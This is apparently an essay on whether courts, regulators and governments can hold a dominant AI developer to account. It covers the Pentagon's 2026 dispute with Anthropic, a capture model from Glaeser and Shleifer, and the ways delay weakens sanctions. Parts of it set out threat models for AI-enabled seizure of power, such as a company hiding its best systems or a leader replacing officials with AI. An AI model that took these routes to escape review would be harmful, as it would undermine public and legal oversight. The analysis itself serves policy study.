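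On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Several agencies began cutting off access that day.

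The second threat suggests that being indispensable may not protect a company from its own government. The more a state needs a product, the more reason it has to take control of it. Anthropic was in a poor position to resist because its restrictions were only contractual. Once the department was running a model, the company could not change it, switch it off or see how the department used it.

Claude also turned out to be replaceable. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and his order allowed at most six months for the transition. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said it was a mistake for the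 Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model". He also said that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

Even so, the government did not stop using Anthropic's models entirely. In April the company offered agencies Mythos, a new model for finding and repairing software flaws, and the court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Anthropic's lead in one important field seems to have been enough to keep some agencies interested while another part of the government tried to shut the company out. If no rival could have matched Claude in the Pentagon's main systems, six months might not have been long enough to replace it.

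Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the law on supply chain risks. She rejected the idea that Anthropic might sabotage its own product, noting that the department had kept negotiating with it after the designation. Her order left the department free to choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic for criticising it.

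The federal appeals court in Washington was more deferential, refusing in April to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing the military's supply of AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three judges questioned at a May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

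Those two judges upheld the designation on 25 September. They found that the department had enough evidence to consider Claude unreliable for military operations, given its restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling against the department, made under a different law, remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

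In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Seventeen former officials from both parties filed a brief supporting the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

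For a company acting alone, the dispute is fairly strong evidence against step 1. The government imposed a severe sanction on one of the world's leading developers within days, over a contract term, while the company was still useful to it. But the sanction did not cripple Anthropic, whose value passed $1 trillion that autumn, and a company with no close competitors might have been in a stronger position than the government. The sanction was also not a later review of a dangerous decision. If Lin is right, the government punished a developer for keeping a safety restriction and criticising those who wanted it removed, so a government that can overrule companies may not use that power against the reckless ones.

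Supporters of the government thought Anthropic was the one seeking unaccountable power. Hegseth accused it of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a supplier of AI for critical missions should not keep control over lawful military uses, but agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review. Both sides accepted that a court could hear their dispute over who should decide how the military uses AI.

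### A company, a head of government and an alliance

A winner's prospects depend on which remaining forum is strongest. The table lists that forum for each actor and what the actor would need to escape it.

| Actor | Strongest forum left | What the actor would need to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| A company alone | Its home government | Weapons or control over essential systems, gained before the government reacts |
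| A head of government alone | Courts and the legislature, while officials and soldiers respect their decisions | AI systems in place of the people who might refuse an order |
| The two allied | Courts willing to overrule the executive, state governments, voters and foreign governments | Control over elections and a lasting lead over other countries |

A company's best chance is probably secrecy. A government can stop a company it sees becoming too powerful, but it may not notice if the company keeps its best systems for internal use. The company would also have to move very fast, since one employee who objects could alert the authorities. If progress stays gradual, a government will have many opportunities to notice and respond, so step 1 looks doubtful for a company acting alone.

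A head of government already runs the executive and so does not have to overcome it. Agencies began to follow Trump's order against Anthropic on the day he gave it, while Lin's judgment against him came six months later. But the courts could still hear the company's complaint and rule against the president, and a legislature can remove a leader or withhold money. Step 1 is more plausible for a head of government than for a company, but only once AI can do much of the work of the officials who carry out such decisions.

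An alliance between an AI company and a head of government would remove the strongest check that each would face alone. The company would no longer have to fear the executive, and the head of government would get AI systems that could replace unwilling officials. Courts might also be less help than usual. The judges in Washington were reluctant to interfere with the military's choice of AI supplier during a war, which hurt a company the government had rejected. The same reluctance would protect a company the government favoured.

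A limited form of such cooperation already exists. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen's critical commentary *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), which cites Politico's reporting, describes a document that leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. This is far from a joint seizure of power, but if the federal government relies on the commitment, it will have no way under the document to punish a company that breaks it.

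State governments can still act when the federal executive will not, as California did when it sued OpenAI less than two months after the White House lunch. Voters can remove the political partner at the next election, if it is fair. Foreign governments can fine the company, seize its local assets or ban its products, but they would be confronting a state with an army as well as a company with better AI. An autocracy that had overtaken the democracies would face no independent courts or free elections at home, so only foreign governments could hold it to account, and they would be doing so from a weaker position.

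## Capture: when those under review are stronger than their reviewers

Even without weapons or an ally in government, a winner could escape a court by intimidating the judge, giving money to politicians who want the judge removed, or hiring enough lawyers to keep the case going for years. These methods are expensive, but they are worth it to the winner whenever they cost less than the penalty.

The earlier calculations of deterrence assumed that a court could punish a failed gamble 80% of the time, whether the penalty was 97 or 2,970. But a laboratory facing the larger penalty has much more reason to spend money on defeating the court. Glaeser and Shleifer modelled this problem in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (working paper 2001, journal publication 2003) to explain why the United States shifted much of the control of business from courts to regulators between 1887 and 1917.

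### Fines and the cost of defeating them

In the model, a firm can take a precaution against accidents, such as fitting guards to its machines. The precaution costs C per unit of the firm's scale S, or SC in total. The chance of an accident is P1 without the precaution and P2 with it.

The firm can also defeat enforcement at a cost of X, which does not depend on the firm's size. Glaeser and Shleifer include any tactic that makes enforcing the law more painful for a judge or regulator than it is worth, such as smears, threats, delay and donations to political opponents. No firm will pay a fine larger than X if it can pay X instead, so X is in effect a ceiling on fines.

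The size of the fine needed depends on the rule. Under strict liability, the firm pays after any accident, however careful it was. The precaution lowers its chance of paying from P1 to P2, so it is worth taking only if (P1 − P2) times the fine exceeds SC, which means the fine must be more than SC/(P1 − P2).

Under a negligence rule, a careful firm never pays the fine. Taking the precaution therefore saves it P1 times the fine on average, so a fine above SC/P1 is enough to induce the precaution. Under regulation, an inspector checks for the precaution whether or not there has been an accident, and detects its absence with probability p, so the fine must exceed SC/p. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that p is larger than P1, so regulation requires the smallest fine of the three.

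Suppose that C = 1, P1 = 0.10, P2 = 0.05, p = 0.5 and X = 1,000.

| Rule | When a firm pays | Smallest fine that works | Scale above which the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | After any accident | 20 × S | 50 |
| Negligence | After an accident, if it took no precaution | 10 × S | 100 |
| Regulation | When an inspector finds no precaution | 2 × S | 500 |

A firm of scale 300 would have to spend 300 on the precaution. Under a negligence rule, the fine would have to exceed 3,000 to make the precaution worthwhile, but the firm could defeat the fine for 1,000. A one-in-ten chance of having to spend 1,000 is an expected loss of 100, less than the precaution costs, so the firm goes without it. A regulator could instead set a fine of 700, which is not worth spending 1,000 to fight. The firm would then expect to lose 350 by disobeying, more than the 300 for the precaution, so it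 complies.

Once a fine exceeds what an offender would have to spend to subvert the court, raising it further adds no deterrence. Becker's model implies that penalties should be severe and rarely imposed, which saves money on police and trials. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that offenders will spend the most to defeat such penalties.

Their paper is not quite consistent about when the firm pays X. It assumes, for simplicity, that the firm buys its power to resist before any accident, but the thresholds make sense only if the firm can wait until it faces a fine. If it had to pay 1,000 in advance, strict liability would fail only above a scale of 500, and negligence and regulation would both fail only above 1,000. Regulation would then be no harder to defeat than negligence. Both versions are realistic, since a firm can hire lawyers after an accident but needs years to get friendly judges appointed.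 The winner of an AI race is closer to the firm that waits, since it could pay for its defence with the proceeds of its success.

Regulation also imposes the precaution on some firms that gain no safety from it, because the regulator cannot tell which firms those are. If half of all firms are like that, regulation in the example is better than nothing only when an accident's harm per unit of scale is more than 40, a threshold that a catastrophe from AI would easily exceed.

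### A decision that makes the firm a hundred times larger

Glaeser and Shleifer's model takes a firm's scale as given, but they point out that a firm able to defeat enforcement has a reason to grow, because growth lowers X per unit of scale. They suggest that businessmen may have built the national railroads and trusts partly to gain political power. The extension below, in which a single successful gamble multiplies the firm's scale, is not theirs, and its numbers are invented.

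Suppose the laboratory has a scale of 20 when it deploys its system, and success will multiply that by 100. On the day of deployment all three rules work, because the fines they need are 400, 200 and 40, and defeating any of the rules would cost the laboratory 1,000. After a success the laboratory has a scale of 2,000. To make it take the same precaution again, the fines would have to exceed 40,000, 20,000 and 4,000, but defeating any of the rules would still cost it 1,000.

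The original deployment also becomes harder to punish. If each unit of scale is worth 1 to the directors, success brings them 1,980. If they would lose nothing by failing, a penalty imposed only on success has to exceed 1,980 to deter them. The court can make them lose at most 1,000, so they keep 980 even after the maximum penalty. A contract that the laboratory signed before the deployment has the same weakness if a court must enforce it afterwards.

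If a regulator acts before the deployment, the laboratory probably does not have 1,000 to spend. But investors who expect success might lend it the money, and a fine of 40 would not stop directors pursuing 1,980. If the required precaution means losing the race, the regulator needs the power to block the deployment.

These results depend on X staying at 1,000 while the laboratory grows. Glaeser and Shleifer point out in a footnote that X rises with S when two equally powerful parties fight, because a corrupt judge can sell the decision to the higher bidder. If X rose in proportion to the laboratory's size, it would reach 100,000 after the success, and all three rules would work again.

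Strong rivals can help keep courts honest, but only under some conditions. When the railroad barons Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould fought over the Erie railroad, each got judges on his side, and Gould won by bribing more legislators with larger sums. Their contest made corruption expensive but did not make the result just. Glaeser and Shleifer mention a more hopeful possibility from Russia in the 1990s, where either side in a dispute between oligarchs could bribe the judge, so each also needed the law on its side to win.

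A rival AI company might also help the public by paying for lawsuits and expert witnesses. It would have less reason to do so if it had taken the same risk and feared the precedent.

### Courts in the Gilded Age

Glaeser and Shleifer's evidence comes from the United States between the Civil War and about 1900, when courts handled most harm done by business. Companies had grown so large that in 1888 a modestly sized Boston railroad had three times as many employees as the Massachusetts state government. By 1900, industrial accidents killed about 35,000 people a year.

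Large companies often got their way in court. Standard Oil's opponents accused it of bribing and intimidating witnesses, putting political pressure on judges and destroying evidence. Families of workers killed in accidents received eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing. In 1866 New York's highest court ruled that a railroad whose negligence started a fire was liable only for the house next to it, not for the others that burned down. The judges feared a liability that "no private fortune" could meet, much as some judges today resist "enormous" liability.

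The evidence fits the model, but some of it comes from campaigning journalists, and Glaeser and Shleifer do not measure whether larger companies subverted courts more often. Several of the historians they cite blame the judges' own pro-business beliefs, and employers would not have needed to win over judges who already sided with them.

The period also counts against the strongest version of step 2. The companies that did so well in court did not stop Congress from creating a commission to oversee the railroads in 1887, or from letting it set their rates in 1906. Victims had become numerous enough to matter at elections. The legal historian Lawrence Friedman, whom Glaeser and Shleifer quote, wrote that their rage counted for little in 1840 but was "a roaring force" by 1890. The reforms came years and possibly decades after large companies had made them necessary. Laws passed that late could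 still make the railroads safer, but a late law could do much less about an irreversible decision.

### Why regulators might do no better

Companies can subvert regulators too, which is the obvious objection to Glaeser and Shleifer. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. Regulators may also hope for jobs with the companies they oversee.

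Glaeser and Shleifer accept that this happens. Their case for regulators rests mainly on smaller fines, which give a company less to gain from resistance. Regulators, unlike judges, also earn promotion by finding violations, so it should take more pressure to make them give up. When a regulator has to go to court, the company faces an organised and well-funded opponent instead of an injured worker.

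Russia set up an anti-monopoly commission in 1992 that was too weak to challenge the country's large enterprises and did not try. Instead, it drew up lists of small firms such as bakeries, some of which paid bribes to get off the lists. An AI regulator could fail in the same way, by inspecting small developers thoroughly while leaving the dominant one alone.

In the model, no rule works once SC/p is greater than X, so the best policy is to have no rules, since enforcement would only waste money on both sides. That conclusion makes sense for a country regulating ordinary businesses such as bakeries, but for transformative AI it is a reason to act while the regulator is still the stronger party.

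### Influence, dependence and weak cases

A powerful defendant may escape punishment because of influence, dependence or a weak case, so the escape alone does not show capture. Influence means the defendant used money, favours or threats to change the result, as in the model. Dependence means punishing the defendant would hurt the reviewer or the people the reviewer serves. A weak case would have failed even against a defendant with no power.

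Others' dependence on a winner could protect it more cheaply than influence would. In the model, X is what the defendant must spend to make enforcement more painful than it is worth. X falls to zero if enforcement would itself cause enough pain by bringing down a bank or closing a hospital. Success with AI might therefore lower the cost of escaping review while raising the penalty needed. Four recent cases differ in how much dependence and influence each contributed.

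### HSBC in 2012

In December 2012, the London-based bank HSBC admitted breaking American laws on money laundering and sanctions. Prosecutors said its conduct helped launder at least $881 million in drug money, Courthouse News reported. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, the bank would forfeit $1.256 billion and accept a monitor under a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. Under such agreements, prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company keeps its promises. Including civil penalties, HSBC paid about $1.92 billion, roughly five weeks of its pre-tax profit. Neither the bank nor any of its executives stood trial.

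The following March, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that they were hard to prosecute, because criminal charges might damage the national or even the world economy. He later withdrew the suggestion. According to The Intercept's *Eric Holder’s Longtime Excuse for Not Prosecuting Banks Just Crashed and Burned* (2016), he maintained for years that prosecutors lacked the evidence to charge the big banks.

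Internal Treasury records contradict him in HSBC's case. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, used them to show that the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecuting the bank. Holder and other senior officials overruled the section because they feared serious consequences for the financial system. The staff were investigating a Democratic administration, and the committee never officially adopted their report, but the records came from that administration's files.

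The main cause was dependence, but influence also played some part. The staff found that Britain's financial regulator had hampered the American investigation and affected the decision not to prosecute. Because the bank admitted the violations, a weak case cannot explain why it avoided trial. A weak case might explain why no executive was charged, since prosecutors would have had to prove what each person knew.

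HSBC still paid a large penalty. It might have had longer to bargain if only one authority had been interested, but the Justice Department and federal regulators hurried to finish before New York State's financial regulator could act on its own. With several authorities involved, HSBC could not have escaped review by capturing just one.

### The SpaceX contracts in 2025

In June 2025 President Trump quarrelled publicly with Elon Musk and suggested that the government could save billions by ending its contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, then the only American vehicle regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. Officials began to review SpaceX's contracts a few days later. In July *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the officials had looked for waste and concluded that the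 government could not end most of the contracts, because the Defense Department and NASA needed them.

This is a clear case of dependence, since it made little difference that Musk had just lost much of his influence with the president. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had the opposite result because the department could move its classified work to other models within months. No other company could replace SpaceX's rockets and spacecraft that quickly.

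The review was a poor example of accountability. It followed a personal quarrel, and it may have found little waste because there was little to find. It also dealt only with contracts, and a court could still have fined SpaceX for breaking the law without grounding its rockets. But the company's position matters more now that it has absorbed Musk's AI developer, xAI. A government would find it unusually difficult to punish this AI developer by cancelling its contracts.

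### OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with it. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company, and investors had no vote, so on paper few review bodies have had more power over the person they were reviewing.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days the board agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

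Sutskever, one of the three, had warned Musk in 2017 that no individual's resignation would matter much once OpenAI was on track to AGI. The threat of resignation proved very powerful when nearly all the staff made it together, but they used it against the board, in a letter that Sutskever himself signed.

Dependence was again the main cause, because the board could dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff. The directors also never explained in detail what Altman had concealed, so employees had little reason to take their side. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events and found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that concern about product safety had not led to the dismissal. The episode is therefore good evidence about how much power a board has, but it does not show what would happen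 if directors accused a chief executive of endangering the public.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The "morally binding" accord that AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 relies on boards like that one. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised to adopt internal controls and hire an independent external auditor to assess them. Committees of the companies' own boards would evaluate the reports. The signatories included Amodei, Musk, Brockman for OpenAI, and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia.

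Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump told reporters that models were so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to inspect, but that federal agencies would "nab" any that did harm. That leaves the government to act mainly after failures. An auditor who found that a successful deployment had been reckless would be reporting to directors who had shared in the success.

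Nobody had brought a case, so a weak case cannot be the cause. The government's dependence on AI probably contributed. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said the race with China would have no second place. AI investment was also supporting economic growth and the stock market. The companies had influence too, because their chief executives negotiated directly with the president. But Trump already opposed strict regulation, so it is hard to say how much that influence changed, and his agreement with the companies is not by itself evidence of capture.

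The accord has some value as a record, because an honest auditor's report would be useful evidence if a state later sued and a court ordered the company to hand it over. The text also says that Congress might eventually turn the steps into law. Rugaber and colleagues quote the computer scientist Robin Jia, who doubted that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing", while another academic thought the accord balanced innovation and regulation.

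### Campaign money in the 2026 midterm elections

Congress could give reviewers stronger powers or pass a law that excuses AI companies, so those companies and their investors have good reason to care who is elected to it. Donations to a reviewer's political opponents are also among the weapons in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. The November 2026 congressional elections were the first general election in which AI money was a large factor.

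Most of the spending went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the main industry network, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Its largest donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Its opponents included Public First, a network backed heavily by Anthropic that wants stronger safeguards, and groups that wanted to make AI money a political liability.

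The table uses totals up to 6 November from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The committees' post-election reports, due on 3 December, could change these totals slightly.

| Side | Spending | Main results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and other industry committees | $27.9 million | Lost a Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
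| Public First and other groups favouring regulation | $44.4 million | Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost; all ten candidates whom two other groups targeted lost |

Sataua, using a different tracker, gives a higher total of $79 million for both sides. Donors gave even more. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in contributions from AI companies and a few wealthy individuals to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors.

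The largest single fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry defeated a lawmaker who had regulated it, but his opponent might do the same. The race may still have made other lawmakers afraid that sponsoring such a bill could hurt them in an election.

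Leading the Future's spending in November seems to have achieved little. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and her opponent attacked her for it, calling her "Data Center Darline". Voters also voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Even before the election, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

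The results do not prove that the other side's money worked better. Nine of the ten defeated targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results, although 56% of voters in one poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

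An industry can lose elections and still keep some influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes how the cryptocurrency industry's main network of super PACs spends money in races its preferred candidates are certain to win, to reward their loyalty. The network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won. Much of the network's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its money, and White thinks its defeats have weakened that fear considerably.

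The elections are evidence that AI companies could not buy a favourable legislature in 2026, but weaker evidence about what a dominant company could do. Investors valued Anthropic at $1 trillion that autumn. A company of that size could spend a thousand times the industry side's $27.9 million for less than 3% of its value, though larger sums might also make voters angrier.

The industry was also divided. Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit behind Public First, so one leading developer was paying to oppose a network that another developer's president had helped to fund. Glaeser and Shleifer's footnote describes this situation, in which rivals of similar strength make influence more expensive for each other. If one developer pulled far ahead, voters might be just as hostile to it, but no competitor could match its spending.

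## Delay: when judgment comes after the power has grown

A winner can escape punishment without influencing anyone if the judgment comes late enough. Delay usually takes less power than capture. A defendant can often delay judgment through appeals the law allows everyone, and sometimes the plaintiff or prosecutor causes the delay.

Delay weakens a sanction in three ways. People give less weight to a distant penalty than to an immediate one. A fixed penalty also shrinks relative to a defendant's growing wealth. And the facts, the law or the defendant's position can change before the court decides.

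### The arithmetic of delay

Economists describe the lower weight of distant penalties with a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which someone marks down a future gain or loss. At 10% a year, a penalty of 100 due in five years counts as much as a penalty of 62 today. At 30%, a rate the founder of a fast-growing company might well use, it counts as much as 27.

In the earlier worked example, a penalty of 125 was enough to stop even the most confident directors if courts could review successes. If the directors benefit from a success immediately but face judgment five years later, the penalty must be 201 at a discount rate of 10%, or 464 at 30%.

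Growth can shrink a fine relative to the laboratory's value much faster. Suppose a fine equals 32% of that value on the day of deployment, and the value then doubles every year. After five years the laboratory is worth 32 times as much, so the fine is 1% of its value.

Yearly doubling is within the range that successful technology companies have achieved. Meta, which owns Facebook, was worth about $104 billion when it went public in May 2012 and about $1.5 trillion in November 2025, so its value doubled roughly every three and a half years. Anthropic went from $183 billion to $1 trillion in fourteen months, doubling about every six months. The table shows how much of its relative size a fixed fine would keep at each pace.

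| Years until judgment | Doubling every 3.5 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 55% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 37% | 3% | 0.1% |

Multiplying these percentages by the discount would count the same return twice. If the laboratory can double its money in a year, that return is its discount rate, and the 1/32 already includes it. A company that expects such returns would also pay a great deal for delay. It needs only $500 million today to cover a $1 billion fine due next year, so it gains by spending up to $500 million on lawyers who can postpone the fine by a year.

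Courts can add interest, but New York's usual rate of 9% a year would raise the fine by only about half over five years. Percentage fines work better because they can grow with the company. European Union competition law, for example, caps fines at 10% of a company's turnover in the year before the decision. Growing richer does not make a prison sentence any lighter, although a defendant may be too old to serve much of it.

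### Legal time and AI time

A large case in an American court can easily last four years. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the speed of AI progress by measuring models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a four-year case would span about 13 doublings, a more than 8,000-fold increase. At METR's older long-run estimate of one doubling every six to seven months, it would span seven or eight.

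Task length does not measure power, so an 8,000-fold increase in task length does not mean an 8,000-fold increase in power. The best public models had reached 27 hours by November. Thirteen more doublings would take them past 200,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person, and nobody has a test for tasks that long. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the measure warned against speculating about horizons of months or years, because people usually collaborate on projects that long, while METR's tasks are self-contained. He added that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work AI can take over, and that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

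Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so progress from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

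AI may also be improving more slowly at real work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths projected from METR's results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

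A company's power depends on its position relative to its rivals and its government, which may have access to similar models. The 13 doublings are therefore better evidence of how outdated a case could become than of how much power a company would gain. A judge ruling in 2030 on a system deployed in 2026 would probably be ruling on one the company had already replaced several times, and an order to withdraw it would achieve nothing.

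Reviewers may also get the facts late. METR spent part of the autumn studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That is a normal commercial reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. But outsiders may have to wait to check them until the evidence has lost its commercial value, by which time it may also matter much less.

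Some sanctions are fast. The Pentagon began cutting off Anthropic within days, partly because it skipped the fair process that Judge Lin later said it owed the company. A judge can also order a company to stop a practice while the case continues, but has to do so before hearing most of the evidence.

### Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp

Meta bought Instagram in 2012 for $1 billion and WhatsApp in 2014 for $19 billion. In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, sued to undo the purchases, alleging that Meta had used them to protect a monopoly in personal social networking.

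Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Meta Victory in FTC Case*, he found that the FTC had not proved that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, whether or not it had one when it bought the two companies. By 2025, Meta was competing with TikTok and YouTube.

The FTC has appealed, arguing that Boasberg should have considered whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, not when the case went to trial (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). An FTC spokesman said Meta's market power was "on full display for everyone to see in 2020" (Bloomberg, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026).

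Meta did not cause most of the delay, since the FTC reviewed both purchases when they happened, let them proceed, and waited until 2020 to sue. Meta won because the judge thought its rivals had caught up, not because it had become too strong for the court. This is close to the opposite of step 1 of the argument. If the suit aimed to restore competition, and competition had returned, there was also less reason to break up the company.

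But the reason for the delay matters less for deterrence than the result. If the purchases were illegal, Meta kept their benefits for more than a decade without penalty. A company considering a similar purchase could reasonably expect the market to change before any judgment. AI markets change faster than social networking did, so a test based on current market conditions would be even harder to meet.

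### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk lost his suit over OpenAI's non-profit mission solely because he filed it too late. The jury's finding on that point in May 2026 was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it (Michigan Public, 2026). Because the jury found the suit late, it never had to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI to breach its charitable duties, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

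Musk, not OpenAI, was responsible for the delay that lost him the case. Time limits also protect people from old claims after memories have faded and documents have disappeared. But they fit badly with a technology whose importance becomes clear only later. Three years is long enough for METR's time horizon to double ten times. A plaintiff who waits to see whether an AI company becomes dominant may be too late to sue, and one who sues early may have little harm to show.

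OpenAI's growth would also have made any remedy more disruptive. Musk put $38 million into the company in its early years (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). By the time of the verdict, it was worth $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman*). A judge ruling for Musk would have had to consider how to undo a structure that thousands of employees and investors relied on.

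The attorneys general of California and Delaware examined OpenAI's restructuring before it took effect, while they still had the power to block it. They allowed it in October 2025, after the company accepted conditions.

### Kenan Evren and the Turkish coup

General Kenan Evren led the Turkish army's coup of 12 September 1980 and was president until 1989. The constitution the army introduced in 1982 gave the coup's leaders immunity, which an amendment removed in 2010. Prosecutors charged Evren and the only other surviving leader in January 2012, as JURIST's *Turkish ex-president faces possible life sentence for 1980 military coup* (2012) reported.

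On 18 June 2014 a court sentenced both men to life in prison. Evren was 96 and had testified by video from a hospital bed, according to DW's *Life sentence for coup leaders* (2014). He died the following May with an appeal pending, so the sentence had not yet taken effect (Daily Sabah, 2015). In 2016 an appeals court overturned the sentence because the time limit for the charges had expired (Daily Sabah, 2016).

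Evren was out of office for more than twenty years before anyone charged him, so losing the presidency did not by itself expose him to trial. The army also had to lose its hold on politics. The Jordan Times' *Former Turkish military chief Evren sentenced to life for staging 1980 coup* (2014), a Reuters report, treated the life sentence as a sign that the prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, was bringing under control an army that had removed four governments in forty years.

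The trial may have meant a lot to the coup's victims, but the prospect of it could hardly have deterred Evren. At a discount rate of 10%, a penalty 34 years away carries about 4% of the weight of an immediate one. Evren was 63 when he took power, so he had little reason to expect to live long enough to face it.

### The election case against Donald Trump

In August 2023 federal prosecutors charged Donald Trump with conspiring to overturn his defeat in the 2020 presidential election. He denied wrongdoing and called the case political. Judge Tanya Chutkan had planned to start the trial in March 2024, but the case stopped while Trump pursued a claim of immunity. In July the Supreme Court ruled that former presidents have at least some immunity for their official acts. The trial had still not begun when Trump won the election that November.

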